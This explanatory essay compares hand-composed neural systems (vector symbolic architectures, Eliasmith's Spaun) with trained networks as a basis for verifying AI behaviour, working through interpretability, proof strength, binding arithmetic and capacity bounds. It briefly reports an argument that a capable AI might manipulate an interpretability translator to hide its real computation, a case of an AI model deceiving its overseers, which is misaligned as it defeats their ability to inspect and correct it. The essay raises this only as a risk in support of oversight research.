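# Hand-composed neural systems and trained networks as a basis for verification

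## What are the two ways of building a neural system, and what does verifying one mean?

A neural network is a computer program made of many copies of one simple calculation. Each copy, called a neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. A common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which usually serves as an input to other neurons. Activations change with the network's input, but the weights of a finished network do not change. What the network can do therefore depends on its connections and weights, and there are two quite different ways to determine them.

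Nearly all of today's AI systems get their weights from training. Developers start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure the error in its output and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only this process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can be odd. One small network learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2) using Fourier transforms, a technique from the analysis of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. A *trained network* is one whose internal representations and algorithm come from optimisation on data.

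The designers of a *hand-composed system* start from the algorithm. They decide how the neurons represent things and which operations they perform, and choose the connections and weights to suit. The main examples are vector symbolic architectures (VSAs), which represent symbols as long lists of numbers and combine them with fixed algebraic operations, and Chris Eliasmith's Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), which builds those operations out of simulated spiking neurons. Designers may still use data. For example, a designer might decide that a group of neurons must multiply two numbers, then use a fitting procedure to find weights that do this accurately. The system still counts as hand-composed because a person chose the multiplication.

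### One task, built both ways

A network that finds the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 can be built by hand. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compare a pair of numbers *a* and *b*. One neuron computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), the other computes ReLU(*b*), and the output is their sum. If *a* is larger, the sum is (*a* − *b*) + *b*, which is *a*. If not, it is 0 + *b*, which is *b*. The network compares the first two numbers and the other two in this way, then compares the two results. It has six neurons, and all its weights are 1, −1 or 0. The calculation above proves that the network works for any non-negative numbers, not only those up to 63.

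In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained their networks instead of composing them by hand. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four numbers, each from a different random starting point. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of possible lists. The researchers then studied the weights to learn how the networks did this. Each network has an attention head, a component that sets how much each number in the list influences the output. It gives a number roughly 3.4 times the attention it gives the next number down, and it copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the answer is nearly always the largest number. The method is reasonable but rougher than one a person would design, and the copying step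 is unreliable for numbers below about seven. This hardly affects the accuracy, because it matters only when all four numbers are that small.

Gross and colleagues were doing *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work back from a trained network's weights and activations to the algorithm the network carries out. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They count this as successful if the resulting understanding lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

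A *feature* is a concept or property that a network represents in its activations, often as a pattern across many neurons. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of both in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He describes what happens when a user asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then activates "Austin". Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prove theorems about features.

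### Specifications, proofs and tests

A *specification* is an exact statement of the property a system must have and the inputs for which it must hold. For the small task, the specification could be that for every list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the output equals the largest number in the list. *Verification* means proving that the system meets the specification. Running the system on a sample of inputs, however large, is testing rather than verification.

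Running the network on every possible input, though, does count as a proof. The task has 64<sup>4</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible lists, and Gross and colleagues could check them all. Nobody can do this for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are nearly 10<sup>47</sup> prompts just ten fragments long. A proof about a large system has to be shorter than a list of its inputs, so it has to use some knowledge of how the system works.

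The design of the hand-composed network already showed how it worked, but learning how the trained networks worked took a lot of effort and left gaps. Using part of what they had learned about the mechanism, Gross and colleagues found a proof that takes about four million times less computation than the exhaustive check, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3% on average across the networks. A proof about sixteen times shorter than that one guarantees 70%. Some of their other short proofs guarantee about 0.0003%, which is a *vacuous bound*, one too weak to be useful. By comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right for 6% of lists. All the proofs were about the same networks, whose actual accuracy did not change. The guarantees got weaker because the proofs had to allow for the worst case wherever the researchers had left something unexplained.

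People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof that covers every input in the specified range, as the argument about the six neurons does. Suppose instead that someone runs a trained network on 10,000 randomly drawn lists and sees no mistakes. By itself, this result covers only those 10,000 lists. But if the draws were independent and the lists that turn up in use come from the same distribution, a network that failed on 0.03% of lists or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. This supports a *high-probability guarantee*, which limits how often failure occurs, given assumptions about randomness. A failure rate of 0.03% would still allow about 5,000 bad lists among the 16.8 million, and an adversary who can choose the input needs only one.

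So for any guarantee, we should ask which property it concerns, which inputs it holds for, and which part of the system it applies to.

The property matters because a sound proof can establish less than a reader assumes. Gross and colleagues prove bounds on average accuracy. A network that is right 99.92% of the time still gets about 13,000 lists wrong, so it does not always output the largest number, even though the theorem about its accuracy is true.

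The inputs matter for a similar reason. Those bounds assume that every list is equally likely. If most of the numbers in an application were below seven, the system would use the unreliable copying step far more often, and the theorem would not bound the accuracy that users saw.

A proof may cover only part of a system. Suppose the six-neuron network gets its numbers from a trained image classifier that reads handwriting. If the classifier mistakes a 7 for a 1, the final answer may well be wrong, even though the proof about the six neurons is still correct. This case deserves the most attention below, because a hand-composed system that deals with the outside world usually needs something to turn images or text into its symbols, often a trained network.

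Verification is thus only one contribution to *assurance*, the total justified confidence in a system's behaviour. The US standards agency NIST, borrowing from an international engineering standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved." NIST adds that assurance is typically relative to a set of specific claims. Tests, monitoring and a record of past use can all supply grounds. A system with no proofs but years of relevant testing might well deserve more confidence than one with a correct proof of an irrelevant property.

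### The argument for designing systems that people can read

If the problem with trained networks is that nobody knows the algorithm in advance, one response is to build a different kind of system. Kralisch, Eris and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *An Investigation of the Frameworks of "Positive Attractors" and "Inherently Interpretable Architectures"*, a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. They present the approach as complementary to mechanistic interpretability, but worry about counting on reverse engineering to explain modern systems in time.

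They argue that explaining an opaque model after the fact requires translating its computations for a human reader. In some proposals, the translator is itself an AI system that answers questions about what another system knows. Translation is harder than reading the computation directly, and it allows for deception, since a capable system might manipulate the translation so that it no longer matches the system's internal computation. If the system instead reasons in a structure that people can read, such as a graph of concepts and their relations, any attempt to deceive would have to appear in the graph too. The series also recommends starting with a small system that is definitely interpretable, enlarging it a little, predicting what it will learn and how quickly, and returning to the theory if the prediction fails.

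This argument is persuasive only if all the reasoning that matters takes place in the graph and the nodes mean what their readers think they mean. Kralisch's own design, in *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, shows how hard it is to meet both conditions. It keeps the agent's picture of its current situation in a hypergraph, a graph whose links can join more than two nodes, and the agent's current objective is visible there. But an ordinary neural network would probably handle perception, and the agent would keep adding new concepts whose meaning depends on their connections to old ones. Kralisch considers a single state of the graph relatively tractable to interpret, provided that people adequately understand what the nodes and links refer to, but does not strongly expect the design to work.

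Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related proposal that leaves much more to learning. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) centers on the quasilinguistic neural representation (QNR), a graph in which each node carries an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes a meaning. Drexler argues that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language, because embeddings can represent anything a word can and much else, such as a particular face, and graphs can express any grammatical structure and more. Machines would read and write large stores of knowledge in this form, and systems built around QNRs could complement or replace today's opaque models.

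Part of the appeal of storing facts outside a network's weights is that weights seem poorly suited to the job. Language models have memorised the first 824 digits of pi, but adjusting billions of weights is probably not the best way to store the last of those digits. A separate store would also be easier to correct. If concepts and rules have more or less separable representations, as Drexler suggests in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, changing what a system knows might resemble editing a set of statements.

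People would choose the format of QNRs and training would supply the contents, so QNRs are not hand-composed in the sense used here. Drexler allows that, in the worst plausible case, a reader could tell what topic an expression was about while its content stayed largely opaque. The proposal therefore offers easier inspection but no proofs. Recent commercial work has the same benefit and the same limit. The essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026) presents Guide Labs' Steerling-8B as the first large-scale language model that is interpretable from the ground up, but it is still a trained network.

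### The argument for understanding the networks in use

Amodei accepts that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his colleague Chris Olah. He thinks people can steer the technology's progress but can't stop it. He argues that because these systems will be central to the economy and national security, they are the ones people need to understand. His goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. He expected it within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the nearer target of detecting most model problems by 2027. On this view, proofs about a readable architecture do little for safety if nobody deploys it.

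The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* criticises interpretability by design more directly. It argues that large networks are hard to interpret mainly because of what they have learned, not because they are made of matrices. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would need to encode an understanding of nearly everything people write about, so it would be hard to interpret whatever its form. The essay adds that engineers spent decades on specialised systems for translation, speech and vision, which neural networks then overtook within a few years.

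A commenter on the essay found a tension in this. Interpretability relies on the assumption that people can turn a trained network into a more abstract, formal description. If they can, then a high-level design for the same abilities exists, and it is reasonable to wish engineers had built it directly. This is a good argument, but it shows only that the design exists, not that engineers could find it without first training a network and studying the result. Training has had the advantage over direct design in finding such solutions.

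Both approaches have run into difficulties since. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to make networks' activations interpretable during training reduced performance too much to be competitive, and that tangled representations returned anyway. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team at Anthropic, Amodei's company, has shifted substantially from its long-term effort to understand networks' mechanisms fully towards work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that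 is right, understanding most neurons is not enough for a proof, which has to account for the rest as well.

This dispute involves two independent claims. The first is that hand composition gives more assurance than training does for the behaviour of a whole system, not just for the parts that are easy to prove things about. The second is that hand-composed systems cannot compete with trained networks in capability.

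## How does a hand-composed system compute with symbols?

Comparing four numbers is already easy to do reliably, so the six-neuron network is little help in judging either claim. A more useful system has to handle structured information, such as the fact that a small dog is chasing a large cat. It must attach *small* to the dog rather than the cat, and reuse the same symbols when the cat is the small one. A conventional program does this with variables, which are named places in memory that hold values. A neural network has only weights and activations, and in the 1980s it was not clear how to build variables out of them.

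### From tensor products to vector symbolic architectures

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were inadequate models of the mind because they had no proper way to represent structure. Smolensky set out to answer them in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). At the time, most networks that dealt with structure gave each variable its own neurons. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven separate pools of input neurons, one for the letter to pronounce and six for its neighbours. The same letter therefore activated different neurons in each position.

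Smolensky represented a variable and its value as vectors, or lists of numbers, spread over many neurons. He joined them with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The sum of the products for several pairs represents a whole structure, and every part can be recovered exactly as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity. The drawback is that the representation grows quickly. If each symbol is a list of 1,000 numbers, joining a variable to its value takes a million numbers, and joining that pair to another variable takes a billion. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason.

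Vector symbolic architectures avoid the problem by making the result of every operation the same size as its inputs. Tony Plate found a way to compress the tensor product back to the original length, and *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) describes it in full. Pentti Kanerva independently developed a version that uses long strings of zeros and ones. Ross Gayler's version multiplies vectors of +1 and −1, and his paper explains the name "vector symbolic architectures", which covers the whole family. None of these systems requires training, because their behaviour follows from the algebra.

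### The operations

*Similarity* measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are identical and about 0 if the vectors are unrelated. *Bundling* adds vectors, and the sum remains similar to each of them. *Binding* joins a role, such as SIZE, to a filler, such as SMALL, and produces a vector that resembles neither. *Unbinding* uses the role to recover the filler from a bound pair. The result is usually noisy, so *cleanup* replaces it with the most similar vector in the codebook, the stored list of known symbols.

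The table gives the formulas for two common variants, for vectors *a* and *b* with *N* entries numbered from 0.

| Operation | Elementwise multiplication (entries are +1 or −1) | Circular convolution (real numbers, vectors of length 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | (1/*N*) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* | Σ *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* |
| Bundling | *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* | *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* |
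| Binding | *c<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* | *c<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>j</sub>b*<sub>(*i*−*j*) mod *N*</sub> |
| Unbinding | multiply by *a* again | convolve with *a*\*, which has the first entry of *a* followed by the rest in reverse order |

In the first variant, binding and unbinding are the same operation. Both 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 equal 1, so multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing.

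### Why random vectors are nearly orthogonal

Designers usually give each basic symbol a random vector and rely on these vectors being nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles), so that their similarity is close to 0. Suppose each vector has *N* entries, and each entry is an independent coin flip between +1 and −1. The product of two corresponding entries is then also equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the sum of the *N* products has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √*N*. Dividing this sum by *N* gives a similarity with a standard deviation of 1/√*N*, which is about 0.35 for 8 entries, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. With 10,000 entries, the chance that two random vectors have a similarity below −0.05 or above 0.05 is less than one in a million.

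A high-dimensional space can also hold many symbols. In 10,000 dimensions, only 10,000 vectors can be exactly orthogonal to one another, but millions can be nearly orthogonal, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Computation Reimagines Artificial Intelligence*. Capacity grows quickly even in low dimensions. *Biological cognition*, a draft chapter of Eliasmith's book *How to Build a Brain*, gives the example of vectors that must be at least ten degrees apart, of which 36 fit in two dimensions and 413 in three.

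### One record, step by step

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, use the description of a small dog as an example. The record binds each role to its filler and bundles the two pairs:

record = SIZE ⊙ SMALL + SPECIES ⊙ DOG

They bind by circular convolution, but the example below uses elementwise multiplication, written ⊙, because it is easier to follow by hand. The vectors have eight entries each. A real system would use a thousand or more.

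| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIZE | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| SMALL | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| SPECIES | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| DOG | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| LARGE | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| CAT | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| SIZE ⊙ SMALL | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
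| SPECIES ⊙ DOG | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record (sum of the two rows above) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Record ⊙ SIZE | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

To ask what size the animal is, we multiply the record by SIZE. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the result has two parts:

SIZE ⊙ record = SIZE ⊙ SIZE ⊙ SMALL + SIZE ⊙ SPECIES ⊙ DOG = SMALL + leftover

In the first part, the two copies of SIZE cancel and leave SMALL. The second part is a product of three unrelated vectors, so nothing cancels, and the result resembles none of them and acts as random noise.

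Cleanup removes the leftover. Multiplying the last row of the table by each codebook vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives 8 for SMALL, 4 for CAT and 0 for LARGE, DOG, SIZE and SPECIES. SMALL has the highest total, so the system returns the stored copy of SMALL. The 4 for CAT is due to chance, and chance matches of this size are common with only eight entries. With 10,000 entries, the result has a similarity of about 0.71 to SMALL, because it is the sum of two nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length and so lies at about 45 degrees to each. Its similarity to any other codebook vector is 0, give or take 0.01. The leftover is as close to the result as SMALL is, but cleanup can't return it because it isn't in the codebook.

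Kanerva's best-known example, from his 1997 paper, works in the same way. Schwartz (2021) reproduces it in a set of lecture slides, *Large-Scale Model Discussion*. A single string of 10,000 bits encodes a record of Pat Smith, who is male and 66 years old. Unbinding the name from this string gives a new string that differs from the code for "Pat" in about a quarter of its bits. The new string differs from the code for anything else in about half of its bits, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

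Cleanup returns an exact copy of the stored symbol, so noise from one step does not carry over to the next. But if noise makes a wrong symbol the best match, cleanup returns an exact copy of that symbol instead. The error rate depends on the number of bundled items, the size of the codebook and the dimension of the vectors.

### Binding by circular convolution

Plate's operation, circular convolution, is easier to understand as a compressed tensor product. Multiplying each entry of one three-entry vector by each entry of another gives nine products, which form a three-by-three grid. Circular convolution adds the products along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges, to give three numbers. For example, the first is *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>. The operation reduces *N*² products to *N* sums for vectors with *N* entries.

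This loses information, so unbinding is only approximate even when the vector holds a single pair. For vectors whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/*N*, the noise variances Plate derived imply that unbinding one pair gives the right answer plus noise of about the same length. The ±1 variant has no noise in this case. The noise in Plate's case points in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to everything in the codebook. Plate says the vector stores enough to recognise the items in it but not to reconstruct them accurately, so he treats a cleanup memory as a necessary part of the system.

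The designer can avoid some of the noise by choosing *unitary* vectors as roles. The Fourier components of a unitary vector all have magnitude 1. Because a Fourier transform turns circular convolution into component-by-component multiplication, *a*\* is an exact inverse of a unitary vector *a* rather than an approximate one.

### Choosing an encoding

Even when the operations work perfectly, a bad encoding can make the answer useless. In Gayler's example, a scene contains a little star and a red star, and the designer represents it as LITTLE ⊙ STAR + RED ⊙ STAR. By ordinary algebra this equals (LITTLE + RED) ⊙ STAR, which also represents one star that is both little and red. The two scenes have identical vectors, so no query can distinguish them. The small dog has the same problem once we add the record of a large cat, since nothing then connects SMALL to DOG. Gayler solves this by binding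 each record to its own vector before adding the records. A proof that unbinding works would not reveal the mistake, but a person can find it by reading the formula.

Sequences need some care too, because bundling ignores order: A + B is the same as B + A. One solution is to bind each item to its position. With circular convolution, written ⊛, the designer needs only one random vector, FIRST, and can generate the other positions from it. SECOND is FIRST ⊛ FIRST, THIRD is SECOND ⊛ FIRST, and so on. The list 4, 3, 8 becomes

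list = FOUR ⊛ FIRST + THREE ⊛ SECOND + EIGHT ⊛ THIRD

Unbinding SECOND gives a noisy THREE, and unbinding THREE gives a noisy SECOND, so the system can use the same vector to find both what is in position two and where the 3 is.

*Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) uses permutation to encode order. A permutation rearranges the entries of a vector in a fixed way. A simple one moves each entry one place along and the last entry to the front. To store A, B, C, the system shifts A by two places and B by one, leaves C alone and adds the three. Shifting the total back by two places gives A plus noise. To append D, the system shifts the whole total by one place and adds D. Multiplying a position vector FIRST by itself, entry by entry, to make the vectors for later positions does not work with ±1 vectors, because FIRST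 ⊙ FIRST is a vector of ones and THIRD would be the same as FIRST.

Kleyko and colleagues give similar recipes for sets, graphs, trees and stacks, and show that VSAs are Turing complete, meaning that in principle they can perform any computation a conventional computer can. The queries above use one half of a pair to find the other, but some queries take much more computation. If a vector is the product of three unknown symbols, they can be identified by trying every combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of symbols in the product. A *resonator network* is faster. It starts with estimates of all three symbols, uses the current estimates of two to improve the estimate of the third, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

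### Solving for the weights

Everything so far is arithmetic that a conventional computer could do directly. The Semantic Pointer Architecture does this arithmetic with simulated *spiking* neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as neurons in the brain do. Its designers find the weights with the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF), which Eliasmith developed with Charles Anderson. The supplement to Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012), *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, sets out the equations. The framework's three principles are representation, transformation and dynamics.

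**Representation.** A group of neurons represents a vector *x*. Each neuron *i* has a preferred direction *e<sub>i</sub>* and fires most when *x* points that way. Its activity is

*a<sub>i</sub>* = *G*[*α<sub>i</sub>*(*e<sub>i</sub>* · *x*) + *J<sub>i</sub>*]

where *α<sub>i</sub>* sets how sensitive the neuron is, *J<sub>i</sub>* is a constant background current and *G* is the neuron's response to its total input current. The designer can pick the preferred directions, sensitivities and currents at random. A weighted sum of the activities then gives an estimate of the vector, *x̂* = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*. The weights *d<sub>i</sub>* in this sum are the *decoders*, and the designer finds them by least squares, the method people use to fit a straight line to a set of points. It takes many sample values of *x* and finds the decoders that make the total squared error as small as possible.

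**Transformation.** To compute a function *f*(*x*), the designer repeats the fit with *f*(*x*) as the target instead of *x*. The weight from neuron *i* in this group to neuron *j* in the next is *α<sub>j</sub>*(*e<sub>j</sub>* · *d<sub>i</sub>*), where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the new decoder for neuron *i*. This weight combines decoding the result from the first group with encoding it in the second. If the function includes a linear step, such as a Fourier transform, the matrix for that step goes into the same formula. Circular convolution is fairly easy to build this way because the Fourier transforms at the beginning and end are linear, so the neurons' only nonlinear operation is multiplying pairs of numbers.

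A group of neurons can also connect back to itself, which lets its state persist or change over time. A synapse smooths its input *u* over a time constant *τ*, following *τ* d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *x*. If the designer wants the state to follow d*x*/d*t* = *g*(*x*), the feedback connection should compute *u* = *x* + *τg*(*x*). Substituting this into the synapse equation gives the desired behaviour. A memory's state should not change, so *g* is zero and the feedback only has to compute *x* to replace whatever decays. Any error in computing *x* makes the memory drift.

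The designer solves for the weights one function at a time, and so knows which function each set of weights is meant to compute. This is the main difference from training, where only the final output has a target. Each fit is approximate. Eliasmith and colleagues used 5,000 samples or fewer per fit, and least squares keeps the average error over those samples small. The error can still be large at some input between the samples, so the method does not by itself give a worst-case guarantee.

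### From images to actions

The NEF can implement almost any function, but it doesn't specify which functions a system should have. The SPA is a proposal for which ones to use. Its vectors are called *semantic pointers*. In computer science, a pointer is a short address that a program can pass around in place of a large piece of data. The address doesn't depend on what the data contains, whereas a semantic pointer is a compressed version of the data. Two similar images therefore have similar pointers, and a system can partly expand a pointer when it needs the details.

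Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), the model in the 2012 paper, is the standard example of a complete SPA system. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons and performs eight tasks. It takes only a series of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters as input, and its only output is the movement of a simulated arm, with realistic mass and inertia, that writes the answer. The letter A followed by a digit from 0 to 7 selects the task. Each image appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length.

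One of Spaun's tasks resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test of finding the rule behind a pattern. Given 1 2 3, then 5 6 7, then 3 4 and a question mark, Spaun should write 5. *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture*, in the documentation for the group's Nengo software, lists the steps for such a task.

A visual system first compresses each 784-pixel image into a vector of 50 numbers. An associative memory, which works much like cleanup, maps this vector to the symbol for the digit. Spaun's designers built the digit symbols so that binding one with ADDONE gives the next. TWO is ONE ⊛ ADDONE, THREE is TWO ⊛ ADDONE, and so on, where ONE and ADDONE are random unitary vectors. Working memory binds each symbol to its position and adds the results, as in the list above.

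Spaun then infers the rule. Unbinding TWO from THREE gives ADDONE, and so does unbinding SIX from SEVEN. One group of neurons computes these relations and keeps a running average of them, which reduces the noise. When the question mark appears, Spaun binds the average to FOUR, and the result is close to FIVE. The motor system expands this symbol into movements of the arm.

Spaun also uses a model of the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, to decide when to store a digit, when to compare two and when to write. The model assigns each possible action a utility based on the current state of the other parts, then selects the action with the highest utility. A model of the thalamus then changes how information is routed between parts of the system. This lets Spaun use the same vision, memory and arm for all eight tasks. Eliasmith and colleagues report that adding the Raven-style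 task required only about 900 more neurons, all in the basal ganglia and thalamus. An additional working memory would require about 200,000.

### How well Spaun performs

| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Draw a digit in the handwriting shown | Drawings keep visual features of the original |
| Image recognition | Identify a handwritten digit | 94% correct on digits outside the training set; people score about 98% |
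| Reinforcement learning | Find which of three choices pays best | Choices follow the rewards, which change every 20 trials |
| Serial working memory | Write out a list from memory | 17 of 22 average scores for people fall within the model's 95% confidence intervals |
| Counting | Count up a given number of steps | 419 ms per step; people take 344 ms, with a spread of 135 ms |
| Question answering | Say what is in a given position, or where a given digit is | Best at the start and end of a list; no matching data for people |
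| Rapid variable creation | Complete a new pattern from a few examples | Answers after 150 ms of simulated time |
| Fluid reasoning | Find and apply the rule in a Raven-style pattern | 75% correct over 40 runs |

On the last task, Eliasmith and colleagues give Spaun a score of 88%, against 89% for people on the matching Raven's problems. They adjusted Spaun's score up from a raw 75% because people choose from eight possible answers, while Spaun has to produce the answer itself. They assumed that whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the choices to two and guessed right half the time. That may be reasonable, but they did not test it. With only 40 runs, the raw score also has a wide confidence interval, from 60% to 88%.

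The working memory result shows a more basic problem with using Spaun as evidence about reliability. Like people, Spaun forgets items in the middle of a list more often than those at either end. Matching this human pattern is a success for a model of the brain, even though the same errors would be a fault in a memory meant to be dependable. A designer could reduce the errors with more neurons or longer vectors, but Spaun already needed a lot of computation. In 2012, a computing cluster took about 2.5 hours to simulate one second.

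### Which parts came from data

Vision is the main part of Spaun that was trained. Spaun's designers trained a network to compress and reconstruct natural images and images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used the network's compressed code as the visual semantic pointer. To save computing time, they built only the last stage of vision from spiking neurons and calculated the earlier stages directly.

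Spaun's designers specified its working memory, digit symbols and motor system by hand. The least-squares fits throughout the model used samples of functions they chose, rather than data about the world. They took two working memory parameters from an earlier fit to human memory experiments, and the synaptic time constants from measurements of real synapses. While Spaun runs, its weights change only in the reinforcement learning task.

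Even the standard example of a hand-composed system depends on a trained network to read its input, much like the six-neuron network with a handwriting classifier attached. If errors are independent, a vision system with 94% accuracy per digit would read a five-digit list correctly only about 73% of the time. The supplement mentions digits from outside the training set only for the first two tasks, copy drawing and image recognition, so the reasoning and memory scores may not fully reflect these reading errors.

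Spaun also has few symbols beyond the digits from 0 to 9, cannot learn an entirely new task, and cannot control where it looks. Eliasmith and colleagues thought that more computing power would overcome many of these limits.

The hand-composed parts also make mistakes. According to the supplement, Spaun's errors come from fluctuations in neural activity, imperfect fits, interference between items in memory and variation in the input. The designers could change the error rates by adding neurons or dimensions, but they had not worked out in detail how these choices affect the number of wrong answers. So although they knew what every part was supposed to compute, they had to run the model to find out how often it was right.

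## What can be proved about a hand-composed system?

Eliasmith and colleagues had to run Spaun to measure its accuracy. The arithmetic that Spaun's neurons approximate is much easier to analyse. Without the neurons, a vector symbolic architecture is a few operations on random vectors, and probability theory gives the chance of a wrong answer before anyone builds the system.

### How many dimensions a set needs

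Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, showed that bundling is the same calculation as *sketching*, a well-studied way of compressing data. Any set *X* of symbols from a codebook of size *d* can be written as a list *v* of *d* zeros and ones, with a one for each symbol in the set. The matrix *P* has the codebook vectors as its columns, each with *m* random entries of +1/√*m* or −1/√*m*. The product *Pv* is the sum of the columns for the symbols in *X*, which is their bundle, so bundling is a random linear map.

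The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about such maps, shows that they nearly preserve lengths and dot products. If *w* is the list for another set *Y*, then

(*Pv*) · (*Pw*) = *v* · *w*, give or take *ε*‖*v*‖‖*w*‖

except with probability *δ*, as long as *m* is at least some constant times log(1/*δ*)/*ε*². The useful fact here is that *v* · *w* counts the symbols that *X* and *Y* have in common, so it is a whole number. If the error is below one half, rounding removes it completely. The length ‖*v*‖ is the square root of the number of symbols in *X*, so *ε* has to be smaller than 1/(2√(|*X*||*Y*|)). Substituting this gives the theorem of Clarkson and colleagues:

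*m* = O(*N* log(*M*/*δ*))

Here *m* is the dimension of the vectors, *M* is the number of pairs of sets to compare, *N* is the largest product |*X*||*Y*| among those pairs, and *δ* is the chance that at least one of the *M* answers is wrong. The O means "at most a constant times", and the theorem does not specify the constant.

Extra queries require few additional dimensions because *M* is inside the logarithm, but larger sets require many more. Testing whether one symbol belongs to a set of 50 gives an *N* of 50, since *Y* has a single member. Counting the overlap between two sets of 50 gives an *N* of 2,500, so the vectors need about 50 times as many dimensions.

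Clarkson and colleagues prove similar bounds for sequences and for bundles of bound pairs, where the vectors are no longer independent. For example, if a system binds *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *a* to *c*, multiplying the three results always gives a vector of ones. Because of this dependence, the dimension they prove sufficient for bound pairs grows with the cube of a logarithm instead of the logarithm itself.

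Some VSAs round every entry of a bundle back to +1 or −1 to save memory. Membership tests still work if the system adds all the vectors and rounds once, since a bundle of ten then has a similarity of about 0.25 to each vector. But if the system adds the vectors one at a time and rounds after each addition, Clarkson and colleagues prove that the first vector's signal halves at every step. After ten vectors, its similarity to the bundle is about 0.002. Random noise in 10,000 dimensions is about 0.01, so the first vector is effectively lost. Two programs that look similar can therefore differ greatly in reliability, and we can prove this algebraically without testing them.

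### A worked example

A numerical example avoids the unknown constant. Suppose the codebook has 1,000 random vectors of +1s and −1s, each with *D* = 10,000 entries, and the system bundles *k* of them without rounding. To test a symbol, it takes the dot product of the symbol's vector with the bundle and divides by *D*. A stored symbol scores 1 plus noise, and any other symbol scores only noise. The noise is the sum of about *kD* random +1s and −1s, divided by *D*, so its standard deviation is about √(*k*/*D*).

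If the system counts a symbol as stored whenever it scores above one half, it makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds one half in the wrong direction. The chance of this is about P(*Z* > √(*D*/4*k*)), where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

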